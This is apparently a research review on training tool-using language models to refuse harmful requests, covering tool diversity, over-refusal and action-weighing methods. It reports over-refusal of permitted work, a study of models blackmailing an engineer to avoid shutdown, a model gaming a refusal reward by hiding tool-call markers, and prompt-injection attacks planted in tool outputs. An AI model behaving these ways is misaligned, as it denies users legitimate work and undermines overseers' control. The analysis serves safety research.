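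Another experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the amount of data isn't decisive for openly harmful tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 to 10,000 safety examples, along with up to 20,000 ordinary tool-use examples. With 1,000 safety examples, the model's harm score on AgentHarm, which reflects how much of the harmful tasks it carries out, had already fallen to 8.61%. Ten times as much data of both kinds lowered it only to 5.01%.

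This experiment doesn't isolate the amount of data either, because a smaller sample also contains fewer tools. ToolSafety has about six examples per tool. If they are spread evenly, 1,000 random examples would cover roughly 840 tools, and 10,000 would cover nearly all of them. The small further improvement suggests that on AgentHarm there was little left to gain from more examples or tools. It remains unclear how much tool diversity matters below about 800 tools.

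### The t-SNE plot

Xie and colleagues also support their claim of broader coverage with a plot. They used an OpenAI model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE. ToolAlign's points lie entirely inside the region that ToolSafety's points occupy.

A plot like this is weak evidence, because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but does not preserve the overall shape of the data. It chooses positions on the plane that minimise

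C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ measures how closely texts i and j are neighbours in the original space and qᵢⱼ does the same for the plane. If two close texts land far apart, pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small, so the penalty is heavy. If two distant texts land close together, pᵢⱼ is tiny and the penalty is light. A group of ToolAlign examples can therefore sit in the middle of ToolSafety's cloud on the plane even if nothing in ToolSafety resembles them.

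The larger dataset also has four times as many points, so it would usually take up more of the plane even if both datasets came from the same source. The embeddings reflect topic, wording and length as well as tools, so long multi-step examples can spread the points over a larger area without adding any functions.

A more useful check would compare samples of equal size in the original space and measure the distance from each test tool to its nearest training tool. *GenTool* (2025) did something similar for tool-use skill, treating a training tool as related to a test tool if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.5 (the maximum is 1). For tools seen in training, performance rose steadily with the number of related examples. For unseen tools, it first fell and then rose. Having only a few related tools in training may lead a model to treat a new tool as one it already knows,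 which would make partial coverage worse than it looks on a plot.

### Evidence from tool-use skill

In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, on four datasets of the same size that covered 10, 40, 100 and 400 tools. Its accuracy on a validation set rose from 51% with 10 tools to 70% with 400. The validation set was small. If it was their set of 100 tasks with simulated unseen tools, on which their main model also scored 70%, the margin of error on the 19-point gain is about 13 points. Vicuna could barely use tools before this training, so a current model may have less to gain.

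The most thorough study is Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 64 simulated apps, fine-tuned 849 models on different selections of apps and tasks, and tested them on apps outside the training data. For a model with 9 billion parameters, training on 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but training on all 64 was clearly best with 4,096 or more. With little data, the model apparently gained more from practising within a few apps than from seeing many of them briefly.

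They summarised the results in a formula for the test score:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, T the number of tasks per app, S the number of starting databases for each task, and D the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with variety, and the second measures how close the model gets to it. When the total N = A·T·S is fixed, adding apps raises the ceiling but leaves fewer tasks for each app. On the largest training runs, which Szot and colleagues had left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions were off by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

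The formula gives the same ceiling whether A, S or D doubles, so it assumes that they are interchangeable and doesn't show that apps matter more than other kinds of variety. Even a few apps can include many tools. The median app has 144 functions, so eight apps would typically offer more than 1,000. The study measures variety across apps and provides little evidence about training on ten tools.

The benefit also varied with model size. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks, one with 32 apps and the other with 64 apps, more databases and more irrelevant data. On AppWorld, a test of phone-assistant tasks, training on the more varied set raised scores by 6.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 3.2 for a 9-billion model and only 0.3 for a 27-billion model. On BFCL, the gains were 3.9, 2.4 and 1.9 points, in the same order. Stronger models may depend less on variety in fine-tuning,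 though three sizes are too few to be sure.

Other studies disagree about how much tools matter compared with tasks. *DIVE* (2026) reports that increasing diversity helped more than increasing quantity. But *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning and found that removing 75% of the tools while keeping the number of tasks the same reduced performance on its own test set only slightly, less than removing 75% of the tasks did. In that study, the number of tools seemed to matter more when tasks were scarce, the opposite of what Szot and colleagues found. The studies use different training methods and models and count diversity differently, so it's hard to say which result would apply to refusals.

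Kinds of variety other than the number of tools can also help. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, varied the wording of requests and the values of arguments. Such values can be repetitive, as in the earlier dataset ToolACE, where most currency arguments are US dollars. Their method generates several candidates for each new request or value and keeps those that add most to the variety of the set so far.

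Greenstein and colleagues produced 1,793 varied examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, and separately on equally large samples of two earlier datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. They then tested each model on examples from the other datasets. The model trained on the varied data scored 73.2% on APIGen's examples, compared with 69.0% for the ToolACE model, and 67.0% on ToolACE's examples, compared with 63.2% for the APIGen model. On BFCL it scored 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen. The training sets were the same size, so quantity does not explain the gain. However, Greenstein and colleagues also chose harder distractors (tools in the prompt that the model should not use), which could account for part of it.

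### Why skill may not predict safety

The result was reversed on BFCL's irrelevance tasks, where the right response is to make no call. Greenstein and colleagues' model scored 92.9%, against 95.4% for ToolACE and 97.5% for APIGen. The differences are small and the tasks concern capability refusals, but the scores show that training can improve a model's calls without improving its judgement about when not to make one.

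Training on many tools doesn't by itself make a model safe. ToolLLaMA, an early model trained on more than 16,000 real APIs, refused none of ToolSword's malicious queries when Xie and colleagues tested it. A more skilled model can also do more damage, because it completes more of the harmful tasks it accepts.

Practice with many schemas also helps a model copy names and fill in arguments, skills it doesn't need when refusing a request for harassment. Variety in harms and wording may therefore improve such refusals more than variety in tools. The shared-folder request from the first section is different because the model has to read that the tool deletes files, so the evidence on tool-use skill is probably a better guide there.

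### The closest safety experiment

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It studied agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the reinforcement learning that taught Claude 4 to be harmless had used conversations without tools. The researchers added tool definitions to these conversations and made the system prompts more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Agentic misalignment fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

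Since the requests stayed the same, new harms can't explain the improvement. The improvement fits Pan and colleagues' finding that schemas weaken a model's refusal signal, because training with schemas in the prompt would let the model practise good judgement when they are present. However, Kutasov and colleagues changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. They also compared some tools with almost none, so we can't tell whether 1,000 tools would work better than ten. And avoiding blackmail is a different behaviour from refusing a user's harmful request.

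### A fixed-budget experiment

A controlled test would train every model on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign examples, and change only how they are spread over tools. Four versions of the training data would separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of the number of functions.

| Training data | Tools | Functions | Harmful examples per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tools | 10 | 10 | 500 |
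| Medium | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Many tools, few functions | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Many tools, many functions | 1,000 | as many as possible | 5 |

In the third version, each of the ten original tools appears in 100 forms with different names, descriptions and arguments, so any improvement over the first version would come from the variety of schemas. Any further improvement in the fourth version would come from new functions, but additional tools may soon stop adding new functions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, needed only 42 capabilities to describe AgentAlign's tools.

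Five categories of harm would fit these numbers, because each tool could then have the same number of examples from every category, even in the versions with 1,000 tools, where it would have one of each. Every harmful request needs a matching benign request for the same tool. The harmful intentions should also stay the same across versions, with only the details adapted to the tool. Otherwise, 500 requests for one email tool might become repetitive, and the experiment would measure the effect of variety of wording instead of variety of tools. The number of tools in each prompt also has to stay constant.

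All the models would be tested on the same unseen tools, say 200 of them with five harmful and five benign requests each. Some of these tools should share a function with the training tools and others should not. Results for requests involving the same tool tend to be correlated, so 1,000 harmful requests provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. If the correlation within a tool is 0.2 (a guess), the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 556. At refusal rates around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two models would then be just under 5 points. The benign requests would show whether a model refuses to use unfamiliar tools even when the request is harmless.

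Each version needs about five training runs, each with a new random seed and a new draw of tools, because the result may depend heavily on which tools are drawn, especially in the ten-tool version. If runs of the same version differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error on the difference between two five-run averages is still about 6 points. The middle version is worth including because performance on unseen tools can fall before it rises, as *GenTool* found for skill. Repeating everything with 20,000 harmful examples would show whether the best spread depends on the budget, as it did for Szot and colleagues.

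Half of the test requests should be openly harmful and half harmful only because of what the tool does, and the training data should include both kinds. If variety matters only for the second kind, the refusals that AgentAlign achieved with 86 tools would be less surprising. If the third version does as well as the fourth, developers could get most of the benefit by having a language model rewrite existing schemas, which is far less work than building new tools.

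## How much useful tool use does refusal training cost?

Refusal training reduces useful tool use only slightly when the training data also contains many benign tool calls. The three models trained on AgentAlign declined 3–13% of AgentHarm's benign tasks, and a Llama model trained on a large data mix that included ToolSafety declined about 2%. The reduction is much larger when benign examples are scarce or have little in common with the harmful ones. It also seems to be larger on legitimate tasks that look dangerous, though few studies include them. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.5 completed only 29% of such tasks.

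### Shortcuts that look like safety

Besides learning the `send_email` shortcut, which links refusal to a tool's name, a model might learn to refuse any request containing words like "exploit" or "password". It might also become reluctant to use tools at all, like the two models that stopped calling the web tool after Nawal and colleagues trained them on plain-text refusals.

These shortcuts have different effects on unseen tools. A rule tied to one tool's name has no effect when that tool is absent. A rule triggered by certain words applies to every tool, so it stops some real attacks, but it also stops a security team from testing its own passwords. A general reluctance to call tools blocks both harmful and benign requests. This reluctance may be strongest with unfamiliar tools if the model has learned to call only the tools in its benign examples.

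A little algebra shows how reluctance can pass for safety. Suppose a model recognises the harm in a share q of harmful requests, and declines a share s of all other requests at random. It then declines a share s of benign requests, and its refusal rate on harmful ones is

R = q + (1 − q)s.

The invented model B from the first section refused 90% of harmful requests with seen tools and 55% with unseen ones. If it also refused 60% of all other requests involving unseen tools, its refusal rate for harmful requests with those tools would rise to 82% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6). The generalisation gap would shrink from 35 points to 8, although the model would be no better at recognising harm.

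The same reasoning applies to real results. After training models on AgentAlign, Zhang and colleagues tested them again with an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Model trained on AgentAlign | Harmful tasks refused, without → with the instruction | Benign tasks refused | Benign task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 79.5% → 88.6% | 2.8% → 18.2% | 63.3% → 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.8% → 97.2% | 5.7% → 29.0% | 64.2% → 49.5% |
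| Functionary Small v3.2 | 88.6% → 92.0% | 12.5% → 23.9% | 53.5% → 44.1% |

Refusing more requests at random, often enough to match the rise in refusals of benign requests, would account for about a third of the extra refusals of harmful requests in Ministral and Qwen and nearly half in Functionary. The rest suggests that the instruction made the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. But Functionary gained 3 points on harmful tasks and lost 11 on benign ones, which few developers would accept.

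### Training without benign examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on only the refusal data in AgentAlign, leaving out the benign examples. Its score on benign tasks fell to about 35%, from 53.4% before training on AgentAlign, whereas training on the full dataset raised it to 64.2%. The model trained only on refusals also refused more benign requests.

Removing the 4,010 examples from other tool-use datasets did much less harm. Task scores hardly changed, but refusals of both harmful and benign requests rose moderately, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller share of benign data.

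Training for too long, like training on too few benign examples, can make models refuse benign requests. This happened in preliminary runs, where the models overfitted to the safety examples, so Zhang and colleagues recommend about one pass through the data.

The benign task score can hide this kind of damage, because it combines two things:

benign score = (1 − share refused) × score on the tasks attempted.

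AgentAlign training raised Functionary's score on benign tasks from 45.9% to 53.5%, even though the model refused some of them. It scored 60.9% on the tasks it attempted, so refusals lowered its overall score by about 7 points. The demonstrations of tool use in the training data had improved its skill by more than that. Ministral's score fell by 6 points, but refusals explain only about 2 of them. The rest of the drop came from doing worse on the tasks it attempted.

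### Why benign examples should resemble harmful ones

AgentAlign's benign requests mostly use the same chains of actions as its harmful ones. A simple classifier can illustrate why this might help. It has two features, whether the email tool is present (e) and whether the request contains a threat (t), and it refuses when the score b + w₁e + w₂t is positive.

Suppose every harmful example is a threat sent by email, and every benign example involves neither emails nor threats. The email tool and the threat each predict refusal perfectly, so the data give no basis for preferring one. Long training of such a classifier tends to lead to the rule that separates the two groups by the widest margin, which here gives both features equal weight (w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1). If we add honest emails to the benign examples, the widest-margin rule gives the tool no weight and depends only on the threat (w₁ =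 0, w₂ = 2, b = −1).

| Request | Score with unrelated benign data | Score after adding honest emails |
|---|---|---|
| Threat by email | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |
| Honest email | 0 (undecided) | −1 (comply) |
| Threat through an unseen tool | 0 (undecided) | 1 (refuse) |

The matched examples fix both errors. The classifier is no longer uncertain about honest emails, and it now refuses threats sent through a tool it has never seen. A language model is far more complicated, but its training loss creates the same incentive.

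Matched examples keep the model from using the tool as a clue that it should refuse, but it may still rely on vocabulary. If only harmful requests mention vulnerabilities, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word. AgentAlign's borderline examples, which include legitimate security testing and medical research, should help by pairing sensitive words with ordinary tool calls.

No one seems to have compared matched benign data with unrelated benign data for tool use. AgentAlign's ablations come close, but they change both the amount and the kind of benign data.

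Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, did run this comparison in chat. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model with its original refusals removed declined only 4% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When benign examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still declined 71%. The model had learned to refuse the harmless parts of the requests along with the harmful ones.

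They then used 248 matched benign examples in training and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Training of Llama 3 | Everyday requests refused | School maths problems refused | Database requests refused | Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals + 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
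| Refusals + 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% |

Fewer than 250 well-chosen examples prevented far more over-refusal than 22,000 general ones, with a small loss of safety. The matched examples seem to have worked because they resembled the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues rewrote them to be less similar, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%, about the same as with Alpaca.

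The damage in the Alpaca row is unusually severe and depends on the training method. When trained with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the Alpaca version refused no maths problems and only 7% of everyday requests. Matched data still reduced refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics, from 67% to 18% on one benchmark, but the share of SorryBench's harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keywords, which can misclassify answers. The effect probably goes in the same direction for tool use, but its size could be quite different.

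### Is it the ratio or the volume?

In the experiment from the previous section, Xie and colleagues also measured over-refusal as they varied the amount of safety data. With 20,000 helpful tool-use examples, Llama 3.1 8B's benign score on AgentHarm stayed almost the same up to 1,000 safety examples and then began to fall. At 1,000, the model refused 14.77% of benign tasks. They then increased both kinds of data tenfold.

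| Safety examples | Helpful examples | Helpful per safety example | Benign tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 14.77% | 8.61% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 2.27% | 5.01% |

These refusal rates are 26 and 4 of the 176 benign tasks. The improvement is probably real, because the 12.5-point difference exceeds its margin of error, which is about 6 points, or about 11 if a model always responds the same way to all four wordings of a task.

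Xie and colleagues recommend "a ratio of 20:1 or lower" between helpful and safety data. Both models were trained at exactly 20:1, so the ratio can't explain the improvement. The second model was trained on ten times as much data, with about ten times as many weight updates, and probably on more tools. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that the volume of helpful data mattered, because the first model had too little to learn to use the tools properly and so refused requests by mistake.

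The part of the experiment that held helpful examples at 20,000 does test the ratio, and its results suggest that going well beyond one safety example in 20 hurts at that size. But a developer with 20,000 helpful examples who followed the recommendation would get a model that refuses about one benign task in seven. A run with 1,000 safety and 200,000 helpful examples would show whether the helpful data is enough on its own. If over-refusal stayed near 2%, the number of helpful examples would be a better guide than the ratio.

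AgentAlign offers a rough comparison at the smaller size. At least a quarter of its 18,749 examples are refusals, compared with about 5% in the smaller ToolSafety mix. After AgentAlign training, Functionary, already a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, refused 12.5% of benign tasks, slightly fewer than the ToolSafety model's 14.77%. AgentAlign apparently used several times the share of refusals without causing more over-refusal. Its matched benign examples may be the reason, but the two studies also used different starting models, training settings and refusal judges.

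### Refusals that spread from public data

A model can also learn to refuse from data unrelated to safety. In an experiment by Kovalenko and Redchych, the model learned from capability refusals, in which a model responds that it lacks a suitable tool. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 20,977 examples, which combined their own office tasks with about 15,000 examples from public tool-use datasets. The public data included 1,751 examples with refusal templates. About 780 examples in one of the datasets, Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic, contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...".

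Before this training, the model called a tool on all 400 of BFCL's simple Python prompts. Afterwards, it answered 374 of them without calling one, and in 255 of those answers it denied having access to the tool in its prompt. Kovalenko and Redchych think the small model generalised the phrases into a template for any request that looked like a computation. Their data may have contributed, since it included an arithmetic question answered without a tool.

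They removed the 1,751 examples with refusal templates, limited the number of public examples that began without a tool call, and dropped the arithmetic question. Other examples took their place, so the mix stayed almost the same size. The table shows the results on BFCL and in the online shop described earlier, where all the tools were unseen.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy on BFCL's own prompts | Simple prompts answered without a call (of 400) | Prompts with no suitable tool, correctly declined (of 240) | Shop tasks completed |
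|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0 | 213 | 74.4% |
| Original mix | 31.4% | 374 | 230 | 79.0% |
| Filtered mix | 84.8% | 0 | 180 | 82.6% |
| Filtered mix + 1,500 "near-miss" refusals | 86.7% | 0 | 215 | 73.9% |

Filtering restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but the model then called tools even when none fitted the request. It picked the closest one, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. The effect was worse in a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, which correctly declined 81% of such requests before training and 35% after training on the filtered mix.

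The near-miss examples in the last row fixed this. Each offers tools that match the topic of a request but can't fulfil it, so the model has to compare the request with what the tools do. AgentAlign's matched examples use the same principle. The near-miss examples worked for the decision they targeted but, as described earlier, they also made the model less careful about irreversible actions in the shop.

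The ratio of refusals to other examples evidently doesn't determine by itself how much tool use a model loses. The original mix had about 11 other examples for every one with a refusal template, and tool use collapsed. AgentAlign has at most three other examples for every refusal, yet the models trained on it still attempted most benign tasks. The damage, including from safety refusals, probably also depends on whether the refusals share a template and whether they respond to ordinary-looking requests.

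The over-refusal also did not show up in the shop tasks. The model that refused 374 of 400 simple prompts completed 79% of the shop tasks, more than before training, so unfamiliar tools did not trigger its refusals. The form of the request is a more likely cause, since the shop tasks came with the same kind of instructions as the office tasks in training. Testing benign use on a single set of unseen tools can miss severe over-refusal, so tests also need requests from other sources.

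### Legitimate tasks that look dangerous

The benign tasks in most benchmarks don't look very suspicious. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested harder ones in *AgentBoundary*. They used language models to write three variants of each harmful task, with the same tools and workflow: a plainly benign task, a permitted task that looks risky, and a forbidden task that looks routine. They ran 1,000 of these sets of four on 17 systems, five of which are in the table.

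| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

A model can fail a permitted task because it refuses or because it makes a mistake. Comparing the two Qwen models helps separate these explanations. The uncensored version, which is meant to refuse less, completed 90% of the permitted tasks, so most of the ordinary version's failures are probably due to caution rather than lack of skill. On these tasks, Qwen's caution seems to reduce useful work by 53 points and increase safety by 31 points. Equally safe models can differ in how much useful work they do. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted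 ones.

These figures describe a deliberately difficult set of tasks, and everyday over-refusal should be much lower. They also reflect everything a developer did to make a model safe, so they don't isolate the effect of one refusal dataset. The developers don't publish their full training data, so we can't tell how many of the tools were new to the models. To measure how much useful tool use is lost on unseen tools after training on AgentAlign or ToolSafety, researchers could run the same four versions before and after training, using tools absent from the data. They would also need to separate refusals from mistakes, and unnecessary refusals from necessary ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks with tools, has a judge that counts a refusal as justified only if a policy, a required approval or a hazard called for it.

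## Does training a model to weigh each action generalise further than training it to refuse?

Published results don't settle this question. In four recent studies, researchers trained models to consider an action or its outcome instead of only declining bad requests, and most of the trained models became safer on tasks outside their training data. But none of the researchers trained a second model on plain refusals from the same data, so we can't tell whether weighing actions caused the gains. On AgentHarm, where a rough comparison across studies is possible, ordinary refusal training did about as well.

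### Why judging actions might need fewer examples

In AgentBoundary, Yang and colleagues describe two requests involving a $50,000 invoice. The first asks the agent to "inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a budget log, but to keep the log in an isolated test environment. The second politely asks for help with an audit, but tells the agent to add an "adjusted" invoice and upload the log to the company's real financial system. The first request is harmless and the second is fraud. A model that refuses requests based on suspicious words gets both wrong, while one that considers which records would change and who relies on them could get both right.

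Refusal training teaches the function F(x, T, h) in one step, from request, tools and history straight to a decision. Weighing an action splits it into two:

e = E(a, T, h), then d = J(e, x)

Here a is the action the model is considering, e is its predicted effect, and d is the decision to act, ask or refuse. The tool's name doesn't appear in J, so a rule such as "ask before an irreversible change that the user hasn't confirmed" applies equally to emails, payments and door locks. E still has to infer from the schema that `place_order` charges the customer, but ordinary tool-use training already teaches models to read schemas. If that training also teaches E, the safety data only has to teach J, and a few examples per tool, or none, might be enough.

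The argument could fail in two ways. A small model may misjudge what an unfamiliar tool does, and then a good J won't help. The model may also learn to write "this action is irreversible" whenever it sees the name `place_order`, so the safety check would again depend on the tool's name. Training can't easily distinguish this shortcut from a real assessment of the action, because it rewards the text and the outcome regardless of how the model produced them.

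The idea that a model needs fewer examples to learn to weigh actions than to learn to refuse is plausible but untested, because none of the four studies varied the number of examples per tool. To test it, researchers would vary that number while training one copy of a model on refusals and another on judgements, using the same tasks and tools for both.

### Making the safety check a separate step

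MOSAIC, described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), is the most explicit version of the idea. The model writes a plan at the start of each turn. It can then write a separate safety check, in which it considers possible harm, irreversible effects, changes to permissions and anything worrying in the last tool output. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its answer or calls a refusal tool, which takes a reason as its argument and ends the task. Because refusal is itself a call, the model has to choose between refusing and acting. In ordinary set-ups, as earlier sections described, models often refuse in words but make the call anyway.

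For training, the researchers used Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so it can collect up to 3 points from its three comparisons. The full reward for an attempt τ is

R(τ) = Σ P(τ, τ′) + r_format − p_length,

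where P is the result of one comparison, r_format gives up to 2 points for well-formed output, and p_length penalises turns of more than 400 tokens. Training then makes the attempts that beat their group's average more likely. The reason for comparing pairs is that a judge who scores attempts singly may give the same mark to an agent that refuses at once and one that refuses only after doing something unsafe.

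The judge, GPT-4o, sometimes rewards needless refusals, even though it was instructed to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases. In one printed example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound-frequency therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file scored highest, with 2.5 points, but a refusal came second with 2, ahead of two answers from memory that scored 1 and 0.5.

The table shows results on AgentHarm and on Agent Security Bench, which tests prompt injection. A direct attack plants an instruction in the user's prompt, and an indirect attack plants it in a tool's output. Each cell shows the figures before and after training.

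| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed (Agent Security Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

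Only Qwen2.5's results fit the simple explanation that a model gets safer by checking its actions. Phi-4 became more helpful and less safe on every measure in the table. Agarwal and colleagues describe these changes as correcting each model's main weakness, which is fair for Phi-4's refusals of benign tasks.

Qwen3's gains can't come from the explicit safety check, because after training the model wrote one on only 0.1% of AgentHarm turns, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5 and 30.5% for Phi-4. Its output on benign tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens a turn to 262. It probably completed more tasks mainly because it stopped repeating its reasoning.

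Much of the effect also seems to come from the prompt. The untrained open models already wrote some safety checks, so their "before" figures evidently include the loop and the refusal tool. That may be why Qwen2.5 starts at 74% here but at 21.6% in the AgentAlign study. Giving GPT-4o the loop and the refusal tool, without any training, raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 92% and of benign ones from 0% to 19%. GPT-5's refusals rose from 0% to 91% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 24% on benign ones. The 0% rates should be read with some caution, because GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11 without the loop and may have been declining in ways that the measure didn't count.

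After training on AgentAlign's plain refusal examples, the same Qwen2.5 7B refused 85.8% of harmful tasks and 5.7% of benign ones. With MOSAIC, which trains the model to weigh each action, it refused 87% and 15% respectively. On the benign tasks they attempted, the AgentAlign model scored about 68% (its overall score of 64.2% divided by the 94.3% of tasks it attempted) and the MOSAIC model 61%. The studies used different prompts and grading set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the comparison gives no sign that training a model to weigh actions works better.

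Agarwal and colleagues' closest test of refusal-only training used a Qwen2.5 model trained with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check. It refused 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than the untrained model with the check. They conclude that refusal-only training is brittle. But this model was still prompted to evaluate safety, planned before every action and learned from comparisons of whole attempts, so it isn't a model trained on finished refusals. Indirect attacks succeeded against it 24% of the time, compared with 33% for the full version, although the paper's text reports that the full version resisted them better. Scoring attempts singly instead of in pairs gave 79% refusals, which suggests that the comparisons help.

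The training also carried over to privacy. On PrivacyLens, which measures whether an agent leaks sensitive information while using tools, the share of runs with a leak fell from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4, though Phi-4 also became less helpful. All of these tests use benchmarks that the models weren't trained on. Agarwal and colleagues say the tools in these benchmarks differ substantially from those in the training data, but don't measure the overlap.

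### Learning when to ask

Refusing a risky action is often wrong, because the user may want it done. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts both requests and tools into benign, malicious and sensitive. The model should carry out a benign request, refuse a malicious one, and ask the user to confirm a sensitive one, such as deleting a directory. If a tool's output prompts a sensitive operation, the model should alert the user and wait.

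A DeepSeek model wrote 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs for training. The agent then works in a sandbox, where software intercepts each call, runs it and returns the result. When the agent asks for confirmation, the sandbox answers yes or no at random. For a sensitive request, the main part of the reward is

R = 1 if C and [(y = 1 and A) or (y = 0 and not A)], otherwise 0,

where C means that the agent asked, y is the answer, and A means that the agent acted. The random answers matter because an agent that always asks and then always acts earns the reward only half the time. It has to make its action depend on the answer.

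For malicious requests, the model earns a reward only if it makes no tool call and clearly refuses. At first, the researchers checked only for the marker that opens a tool call, and the model learned to attempt calls without it. They then trained a classifier to confirm that the reply was a refusal. This part of the method is ordinary refusal training, except that the model learns from a reward instead of imitating examples.

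The table compares two model sizes. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better except for attacks.

| Model and defence | Own malicious requests | Agent-SafetyBench | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | BFCL | Own benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.9 | 15.3 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 56.0 |
| 7B, prompt guard | 35.0 | 44.6 | 4.0 | 91.0 | 46.3 |
| 7B, trained on requests | 99.2 | 69.9 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 97.0 |
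| 7B, trained on requests and tool outputs | 99.9 | 50.1 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| 14B, none | 5.6 | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 |
| 14B, prompt guard | 64.9 | 91.5 | 0.1 | 59.3 | 4.3 |
| 14B, trained on requests | 97.3 | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 92.5 |
| 14B, trained on requests and tool outputs | 99.2 | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 94.6 |

The trained models score 97 or more on the researchers' own malicious requests but 43.5 to 88.8 on the public benchmark. DeepSeek wrote both the training requests and the researchers' malicious requests, so the models may have learned its style or typical scenarios. The public benchmark also contains different risks, and the researchers scored it more strictly than its creators did, so unfamiliar tools are only one possible reason for the gap.

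Caution about requests didn't reliably carry over to tool outputs. In the 14B model, training on requests alone raised the success rate of InjecAgent attacks from 12.4% to 51.4%. Adding tool outputs to the training cut that rate to 3.0% but halved the model's score on Agent-SafetyBench. If the models had learned one general habit of weighing consequences, training on one source of harm should have helped with the other.

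Results on harmless tasks show the same split. Both trained 14B models improved on the researchers' own benign tasks but lost about 27 points on BFCL, much as the invented model D from the first section works well on familiar tasks and poorly elsewhere. On BFCL's live version, the score fell from 74.8 to 32.2 after training on requests and to 42.2 after training on both. Only the 7B model trained on both lost little on BFCL, although Sha and colleagues say this of the aligned models generally. Without a breakdown of the errors, we can't tell whether the models refused, asked for confirmation or made faulty calls.

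The researchers compared their models against no defence and against the prompt guard. They could have added a refusal-only baseline with a small change, by removing the sensitive class and its confirmation step and training on the rest.

### Rewarding the outcome

ToolHazard, by Mou and colleagues, uses a reward that discourages a model from simply refusing when it finds a planted instruction:

R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

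The first term measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and the second measures how much of the attacker's task it completed. An agent that completes only the user's task earns 1, and one that completes only the attacker's earns −1. Refusing everything earns 0, the same as completing both tasks.

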